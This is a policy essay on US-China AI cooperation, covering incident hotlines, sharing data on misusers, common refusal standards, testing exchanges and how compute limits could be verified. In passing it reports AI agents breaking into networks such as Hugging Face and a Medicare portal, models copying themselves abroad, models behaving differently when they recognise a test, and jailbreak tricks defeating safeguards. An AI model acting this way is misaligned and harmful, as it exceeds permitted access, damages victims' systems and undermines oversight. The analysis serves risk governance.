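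Chinese experts' statements are weaker evidence of concern than they may seem. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works, opens by calling on the two countries, as major AI powers, to advance AI's development and governance for the sake of human civilisation and the shared well-being of the international community. Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, had used nearly the same words in May. Individual scholars may well believe what they write, but statements that follow the ministry's wording so closely should not count as independent opinions.

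### The American record at home

The United States has more capacity to test frontier models than its president's speeches suggest. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine new models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and shifted its focus to national security and competition, but it still tests models, including Chinese ones. Washington has also shown that it will intervene when a model worries officials. In June it ordered foreigners' access to two Anthropic models cut off, a more drastic step than any Beijing is known to have taken against a Chinese developer over a model's hacking abilities.

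Trump opposes new AI rules. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice can usually prosecute people only after they have committed a crime. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump also dismissed fears of an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage.

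Individual US states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its law, unlike China's rules for generative AI, covers some of the risks from models that companies use only internally. State laws are the strongest American rules on the gravest dangers from AI, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

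Roytburg observes that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy are not fully consistent. Within the same week, Trump rejected international control of AI and Bessent proposed an alert system to China. These positions are compatible, since governments can exchange warnings about accidents without regulating anyone. Bessent's hope of exchanging methods for testing models before release is harder to reconcile with Trump's views. An administration that doesn't want to require such tests at home has little to offer in a negotiation about them, and Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether the president would support what the treasury secretary agrees to.

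### Are the talks sincere?

Sceptics think that Beijing uses the talks to gain time and prestige. John Czin, a China specialist, told NPR in May that Chinese leaders wanted relief from American pressure so that they could "fortify themselves for the next round" (KNPR, 2026). After Shenzhen, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quoted the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen as saying that Xi's goal had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought that China had gained strategic space and the United States had gained nothing.

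Xi has presented himself as a responsible leader on AI at three summits, but no Chinese company is known to have changed its behaviour as a result. Shen, the former Chinese official, said that China had learned to fulfil its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once.

There are sceptics in Beijing too. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They correctly expected more American controls whatever happened in the talks. The Commerce Department's new chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

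The evidence that China is stalling, however, comes mostly from trade. Apart from soybeans, China has bought only a fraction of the farm goods it promised, and its rare-earth shipments remain far below their earlier level. In those cases Washington wanted something specific and Beijing withheld it. Beijing has made no comparable promise on AI, except perhaps the November exchange. Washington also proposed the notification mechanism, which makes it less likely that the AI talks are just a Chinese stalling tactic.

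Rubio said that China will always act in the interest of its own system, and the United States in the interest of its own. He was explaining why the two countries would often disagree, but his point is also a better reason to think that cooperation could last. If he is right, sincerity matters less than it seems, because a government that expects to be blamed one day for a criminal's attack, or for an accident in one of its laboratories, has a selfish reason to want a way to explain itself quickly.

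Self-interest would also limit what each government shares through the channel. A report could reveal a government's capabilities, and the government may also not want to admit that one of its companies has been careless. It would probably report an accident that the other government was about to discover anyway, but might well stay silent about one it could hide.

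## Warning channels, common safeguards and joint research

The United States and China could cooperate in four modest ways without limiting what either of them builds. They could warn each other of accidents, share information about people who misuse AI, make their models refuse the same dangerous requests, and exchange methods for testing models. Chan proposed the first three in January 2026, and the fourth appears in almost every plan for the government talks. The main difficulty is that information good enough to help the other country protect itself may also help it compete.

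### The incident channel

EconoTimes reports that Bessent has said the channel will let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, for example, Washington would warn Beijing. Beijing could then disconnect the affected computers, look for the agent in other networks, and treat the break-in as an accident rather than espionage.

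Chan instead wants a hotline for crises that may involve non-state actors, who could disguise an attack to look as if it came from the other country. If a gang used an American model and rented Chinese servers to cause a blackout, it is unclear which government, if either, would have to send an alert.

A government's warning about an accidental intrusion is most believable if it arrives before the receiver has noticed anything wrong. A government that was spying would not reveal its own break-in, so an early warning is strong evidence of an accident. The same warning is weak evidence once the victim has found the intruder, because a guilty government would send it too.

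But a government can give early warning only if it learns of an incident early. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up. These centres exchange short, formatted messages around the clock about the two countries' arms control agreements. A government knows where its own missiles are, but it depends on AI companies for most of the information about their models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16 and that OpenAI did not disclose its own part until July 21. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could hardly have explained the attack before July 19, when OpenAI's alarm went off.

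Such a channel would be much more useful if AI companies had a legal duty to report incidents within hours. Al-Sayed considers it pointless unless the state also regulates these companies, but that is slightly overstated, since a company whose agent has broken into a foreign ministry has its own reasons to ask the US government for help. China may have an advantage here, because by early 2025 all three of its AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, according to RAND.

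Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system must make. The table applies them to the channel, and the last column gives one possible set of answers.

| Choice | What the governments have said | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompt warning | Keep accidents from looking like attacks |
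| Sender and receiver | The two governments, with no office named | A duty office in each country, with AI engineers on call |
| Type of incident | "Serious" ones involving a country's own models (Bessent only) | An AI agent loose in the other country's systems, or the theft of a dangerous model |
| Actual harm or near misses | Nothing | Both, once an agent has crossed the border |
| Duty to report | Nothing | Voluntary at first |
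| Anonymity | Nothing | The sender may withhold the company's name |
| What happens next | Nothing | A receipt within an hour and a full reply later |

The threshold for an alert is the hardest choice. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal would have met a threshold based on whose computers an agent enters, but probably not one based on damage, because it did not reach anyone's medical records. A threshold based on entry is better at preventing misunderstandings, because a victim may react before it knows what the intruder has done. But it would also produce more alerts, and officials who receive a trivial one every week may overlook an important one. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers work only if it is clear who has the necessary data at each stage. A developer cannot report that its model has copied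 itself abroad if it cannot see the copies.

Staffing is also undecided. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Trade officials run the current talks, and few of them could judge at short notice from a computer log whether an incident was accidental. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated channel because existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, agreed procedures and resilience.

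The channel would also need protection against forgery, since a criminal could use a false alert to start a crisis or cover up an attack. For the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963, each country prepared tapes of random characters to encode its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy in the other's capital. Only someone with the right tape could send a message that decoded properly, and neither country had to reveal its more sensitive codes. Digital signatures could now serve the same purpose, if officials exchanged the keys in person. A signature proves who sent an alert but not that the alert is true, so the sender should include details that the receiver can check, such as when the agent connected and from which addresses.

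Some details would be risky to send. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws, and the receiver's hackers would learn how to use such a flaw from a warning that described it. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Microsoft said in 2022 that this rule had probably helped hackers based in China. An American alert could leave out the flaw and list only the computers to disconnect, but then the victim would remain open to the next intruder.

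### Hotlines that worked and calls that went unanswered

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, during which a long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces the agreement to an American paper of December 1962 about the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication. The line carried text, which gave each side time to translate a message and think before answering. In June 1967 American carriers launched aircraft after an attack on the USS Liberty, an American ship in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. An AI alert would be used in much the same way, to explain an event that the other side can see and might misread.

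The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and signal their intentions, and it banned mock attacks. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, although relations between the two countries also improved in the 1970s.

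*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a similar arrangement for AI, modeled on the maritime consultation agreement that the United States and China signed in 1998. It argues that such dialogues last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The 1998 agreement has a mixed record. It did not prevent a fatal collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, and China cancelled its meetings in August 2022 in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. AI also differs from the maritime case because a navy can order its captains to follow the rules, while the US government does not command OpenAI's engineers.

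China has often failed to answer American calls in a crisis. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes how President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After the 2001 collision, the foreign ministry waited 12 hours before answering the American ambassador. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart about the Chinese balloon the United States had just shot down. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune (2023) that Chinese officers answered test calls and holiday greetings but were reluctant to use the line for anything substantive.

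According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to talk to foreigners, and the leaders may take days to agree on a response. They add that Beijing thinks hotlines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. Beijing could object to an AI channel for the same reason if it allowed American companies to run reckless tests and apologise afterwards.

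Chinese officials did take a call in the autumn of 2020, when they feared that the United States was about to attack, and General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart. They wanted to know what the United States was doing, whereas the balloon call would have required them to explain China's own actions. So they would probably accept an American warning about an American accident, but might be slow to send one about their own. Freeman and McFarland favour a text link that lets a junior officer confirm receipt without replying, an idea they take from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl. American officials would then at least know that their message had arrived.

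The channel that Bessent describes may not cover military systems. In a scenario from Lawfare, an American drone loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea. The Pentagon would want to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone did next was unintended. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents, because he fears that one country's automatic cyber defences could look like an attack to the other's, and that the two systems could escalate before anyone understood what had happened. A hotline would be too slow to interrupt an automated exchange that lasts seconds, but it could stop people from continuing the exchange afterwards.

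### Information about people who misuse AI

Chan's plan for sharing information about threat actors would begin with developers, which can see what their users type. Government agencies or industry groups in one country would tell their counterparts in the other what an attacker had tried to do, with examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and the people possibly involved. The receiving country's developers could then search their own accounts for the same patterns, and its police could look for the attackers. Without such sharing, a gang that loses its account with an American company may open one with a Chinese company, and neither company would see all of the gang's activity.

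This kind of sharing has worked against drug dealers. In 2017 American officials gave Chinese police the online nickname of a fentanyl seller. The police used it to build a case, and in 2019 a Chinese court convicted nine people. However, Beijing suspended cooperation on drugs and cross-border crime in August 2022, also because of Pelosi's visit. An exchange about AI misuse could end just as suddenly.

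The information could do harm if it reached the wrong people. A prompt that tricked a model into helping with an attack might work for the next person who tries it. A report that names a hacker reveals that somebody has been watching them, and perhaps how. This matters most when the hacker also works for the government receiving the report. In 2020 American prosecutors charged several Chinese members of a group that, according to security researchers, spied for the Chinese state and stole from video-game companies. If Washington sent Beijing a file on such a group, the group might learn which of its methods to change.

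A similar agreement between the two governments has failed before. In 2015 they promised not to steal trade secrets online with the intent of helping their own companies, but as ChinaTalk notes, neither trusts the other to judge "intent". They could avoid some of that problem by sharing technical facts about an attack before naming suspects. Companies can use a list of internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files to block an attack without anyone having to agree on who was behind it or why.

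At a Brookings event in October 2026, Chan proposed an even smaller first step, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This "selective sharing" could begin with discussions of incidents that are already public. The discussions would give either side almost no new information. Their main value would be to show whether officials on both sides can discuss an incident without turning it into an accusation.

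### Common guardrails

A common set of guardrails, meant to prevent safety arbitrage, would specify what models in both countries should refuse to do. The governments would exchange lists of chemical, biological and cyber tasks, and developers would train their models to refuse these tasks and add filters to catch what the training missed. This promise is fairly easy to check, unlike most promises between rivals, because anyone with access to a model can ask it for something forbidden and see whether it refuses.

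American tests suggest that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite US government research on DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025. It gave harmful answers 94% of the time when testers used well-known tricks for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. Tech Policy Press mentions a later evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons. These results support a common standard, but they also mean that Chinese developers would have to change more than American ones, at least at first.

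A detailed common list of forbidden requests would be a useful guide for terrorists, so the governments might exchange general descriptions and keep the exact test questions secret. Knight and Singer write that current safeguards fail against skilled attackers while blocking legitimate requests from cybersecurity and biodefence researchers. The problem is worse for hacking than for biology, because a company looking for flaws in its own software asks a model the same questions as an attacker. China would also have to leave political content off the list, since Washington would not agree to refuse requests that Beijing considers subversive.

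Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so any rule for such models has to apply before the developer publishes the weights. The developer could hold back a dangerous model, as Xiao suggests, or remove dangerous material from the training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models on text after filtering out hazardous biology. The models still resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps of extra training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that an attacker put in the prompt.

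Filtering works better for biology than for hacking. A model can program very well without learning how to make a virus more contagious, but breaking into computers mostly takes ordinary programming skill. Common rules could therefore limit what future open-weight models learn about pathogens, while doing much less to prevent cyberattacks. Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that both countries have a growing interest in overseeing the most advanced open-weight models. O'Hanlon mentions screening people who want access to advanced equipment for making DNA, a safeguard that works whichever model an attacker has used.

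### Testing methods and safety research

In an exchange on testing, a laboratory or government institute in one country would explain how it tests for a dangerous ability, and its counterpart would use the method on its own models. Both countries have something to learn, since tests for extreme risks are new and largely unstandardised in each, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These tests are also hard to design, because a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities.

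Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine what such work could give away. They use "cooperation" broadly, for joint projects and also for separate work towards an agreed goal. They identify four risks:

1. The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
2. It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
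3. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weaknesses of a power grid.
4. It could give a rival the opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then consider how far each risk applies to four areas of research:

| | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
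| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely, with some exceptions | Avoidable if checks cover only known facts | Possible, through chips or inspections | Possible, through hidden back doors |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable on most subjects | No direct opportunity, but states may bend the rules |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but the effect may be small | Less likely, because all parties share it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Most exposed, through misuse or tampering |
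| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible, through methods that bring out hidden abilities | Depends on the subject | Possible in joint tests |

Verification mechanisms do well in the assessment because they check a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, and can do so without revealing much else. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty lets countries photograph each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals also have a special reason to develop verification tools together, because neither would trust a tool that the other had built alone. The main danger is that one rival might hide a weakness in the tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people to find flaws in it.

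The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a Cold War precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured the force of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to try out methods for checking a treaty that limited the size of such tests. Both countries ratified the treaty two years later.

Protocols are written procedures and standards that mostly record what both sides already know. Examples include a safety framework for developers, a standard for protecting model weights and a common definition of an AI incident. The new channel lacks such a definition. The risk is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

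Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. It can be used for many purposes, including harmful ones, and a partner could tamper with it. Some of it, such as general software for running tests, carries less risk.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, and tests of dangerous capabilities are especially sensitive. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, and their techniques can also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite the prompt "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became part of some commercial systems. A good test also gives developers a score to aim for, even if the ability it measures is harmful. Testing for cyberattacks on infrastructure may require secret knowledge of how that infrastructure works. Tests for bias or false information and work on the theory of testing raise few of these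 problems.

Bucknall and colleagues did not measure any of these risks or compare the benefits of the four areas, so the least risky area may not be the most valuable. All 22 researchers work at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might judge some subjects differently. For example, Chinese chip makers might be more nervous than American ones about showing foreigners how their hardware works.

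To reduce the danger, Knight and Singer, whose proposal centres on testing, want the two countries to share how they look for risks but not what they find. Experts could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, without revealing its most effective techniques. Experts could also compare safety rules for laboratory trials of whether AI helps people make pathogens, and harmless substitutes for the dangerous organisms. Knight and Singer would allow discussion of safeguards outside the model, such as filters, but rule out anything that requires access to its inner workings.

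Sheehan would judge each technique by how much it improves safety relative to capability. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure either percentage reliably in advance. Telling a model to think step by step, for example, looked like a small trick before it became a major source of progress. At the Brookings event, Sheehan named some subjects where the balance looks good, such as how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that contain them. After the events of July, American companies might have as much to learn about containment as Chinese ones.

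### Sharing nuclear locks

People who want to share safety methods with China often cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for these locks in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries would benefit from fewer accidents, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. RAND adds that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped, and that a lack of such contact made sharing with China and Pakistan harder.

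The comparison works less well for methods that change the model itself. RAND points out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer and more useful, but can also teach it to follow the Communist Party's values. A test of hacking ability can become a training exercise for hackers. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs. Another difference is that the locks already worked when the United States shared them, but Sheehan says even the leading AI scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful.

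Sharing safety technology could backfire even if the technology works. American officials feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, and RAND worries that more reliable AI might encourage China's military to use it more widely. RAND therefore considers it safer to cooperate on non-technical subjects, such as incident reporting and risk management.

Some AI safeguards, such as better protection for model weights, resemble a lock because they prevent theft without making the model more capable. But better protection would also keep American spies out of Chinese systems, so Washington might hesitate to help China with it.

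### How much should the talks cover?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the government talks to be a regular exchange between technical experts, with no negotiation. They cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. In their view, each country already wanted humans to control those weapons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow once the two sides trust each other more.

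The subjects they would exclude include export controls and any pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models. They think Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and note that the Trump administration encourages open models at home. But they would welcome joint work on making open models more secure.

Knight and Singer, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite with approval, agree with much of this but also want a common baseline for the gravest dangers. They compare it to the safety standards that Boeing and Airbus both follow while competing. They would bring in researchers from Chinese laboratories and universities, and have Britain act as a go-between when relations are bad. A common baseline is more ambitious than an exchange of views because somebody has to negotiate its contents.

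Several Chinese authors want to go further. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries mean the same thing by it. Zheng would start with red lines between the two countries and then promote them in international forums. Qi, whose position is closer to that of MacCarthy and Schonander, would begin with parallel safeguards and limited technical exchanges.

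Americans also disagree among themselves. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the talks should cover a possible slowdown in AI development. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework, partly because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

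Part of this dispute is already out of date. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought the next phase of talks could not produce the crisis mechanism with agreed red lines that the analyst Paul Triolo had proposed. Two months later, the governments agreed to set up the incident channel, though without red lines.

Keeping export controls out of the talks seems wise, even though it leaves Washington with less to offer. If China made its models safer only in return for chips, it might stop if the chip shipments stopped. Sheehan also doubts that any country would do safety work properly as a concession, and thinks Washington should walk away if Beijing only wants to bargain.

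Leaving out restrictions on open-weight models would be a more serious omission. Almost all of China's models are open, so common guardrails would have little lasting effect on them unless the two governments also discussed what developers should do before release. They could start with biology, where Chinese experts have proposed their own limits and filtering the training data shows some promise. Any rule would have to apply to American open models too, which would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss it as a trick to hold China back.

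## Limits on AI development and how they could be checked

Some proposals go further than warnings and joint research and would limit AI development itself. Some people want red lines, which are bans on particular abilities or uses. Others want to slow development of the strongest models or halt work on superintelligence. Under any of these limits, a government would give up something that its rival might secretly keep, so they all depend on verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

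### Who wants what

Zheng, one of the Chinese experts who favour red lines, concedes that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was largely symbolic, but sees it as evidence that rivals can agree about risks that neither would accept. States can easily announce red lines, but it is often hard to check whether they keep to them. Testers can check whether a published model will help someone work on a pathogen, but outsiders cannot see whether an army's officers let software choose targets.

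In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They said the world lacks the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

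*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slowing AI progress. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

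On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most concrete is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants the US government to talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls.

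These measures would cause only short delays. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The postponed training run would delay dangerous abilities by two or three days. These figures come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that Washington could impose such waits without Beijing's help, because the waits are shorter than the American lead of about half a year.

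Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, which would require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate the deal. If Beijing insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, and wants a full stop instead.

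Drafts of a treaty to halt AI development go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable in general, since better methods could make up for having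 fewer chips.

People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that each took four or five times the permitted amount of training. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of control. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would sacrifice useful technology and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the new powers. They also say neither government is worried enough to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency measures.

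### The case against a slowdown

Opponents in the West mostly say that a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning the race matters most. The objection is strong against a long American pause, during which Chinese companies would catch up, but weak against a 60-day wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

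Beijing's objection is almost the reverse, that China would be accepting limits on its development while American controls kept it behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. It is hard to see why China would agree to those terms. Verification might give Washington something to offer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries if inspectors could see how buyers use exported chips.

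Another complaint is that pacing is too vague to judge. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try it eventually, but writes that nobody knows what it means or how it would work. He thinks a pause would be a blunder because development might resume in worse conditions. A US-China deal on pacing or a pause looks remote. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, and nothing the two governments have announced since then limits what either may build.

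### What a banned training run would need

Treaty drafts usually measure training by the number of computing operations it takes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, four of which set a limit. Two of the four would ban training runs above 10^27 operations.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages at 40% of its top speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is

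10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290,000

At about one kilowatt each, the chips would draw 290 megawatts, as much as some 240,000 American homes. By Epoch AI's estimates of their size, Colossus 2 could finish the run in 25 days, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger would need almost a year. A run of this size is hard to hide. The lower limits in other proposals would be much harder to enforce:

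| Limit on operations | Who proposes it | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Two proposals, as a ban | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |
| 10^25 | One proposal, as a ban | 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts |
| 10^24 | MIRI, as a ban | 290 | 290 kilowatts |
| 10^22 | MIRI, as the level where supervision begins | 3 | 3 kilowatts |

This is why the MIRI draft sets such a low limit on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

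### Finding the chips

Verification would begin with each country declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and what those chips do. Baker and colleagues divide the remaining work into checking that the declared centres do what their owners say and checking that there are no undeclared ones.

Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Inspectors could also work out roughly where a chip is from how long it takes to answer signals from servers around the world. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so this method needs more secure chips.

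The totals should match the factories' records. New chips are fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three firms make the fast memory they need. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspection. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. A government that had all of them could carry out three of the example's runs at once.

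Undeclared data centres can be sought through their heat and electricity use. Satellites can look for cooling equipment without the host country's permission. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, usually has cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays the same day and night, but cryptocurrency mines have one too, and access to the records depends on the utility handing them over.

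These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one with 100,000 would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

If suspicions remained, inspectors could demand a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse. But no member has ever used this right (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Washington and Beijing would probably be reluctant to let inspectors into a military computing centre.

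### Checking what the chips compute

A developer could still carry out a forbidden training run in a declared data centre. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to detect this, and much later work builds on it. Each chip would periodically record a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run each fingerprint came from. Inspectors would then repeat part of that run to check the developer's answer.

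Examining a small sample of chips can be enough to detect a banned run. Suppose a country owns two million chips and secretly uses 290,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors examine 20 chips at random, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one that was used in it.

However, repeating part of a run could expose a company's most valuable secrets. It would have to happen on computers that both governments trusted, which would have to be built first. Baker and colleagues describe other technical methods, such as security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. If a site used much more power than its declared work required, inspectors would know that the declaration was incomplete.

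Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be fast enough to send answers to users, but too slow for many groups to train a large model together efficiently. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

Most of the technical methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Governments can already use spies, interviews and whistleblowers, although nobody knows how well these would work against a determined state.

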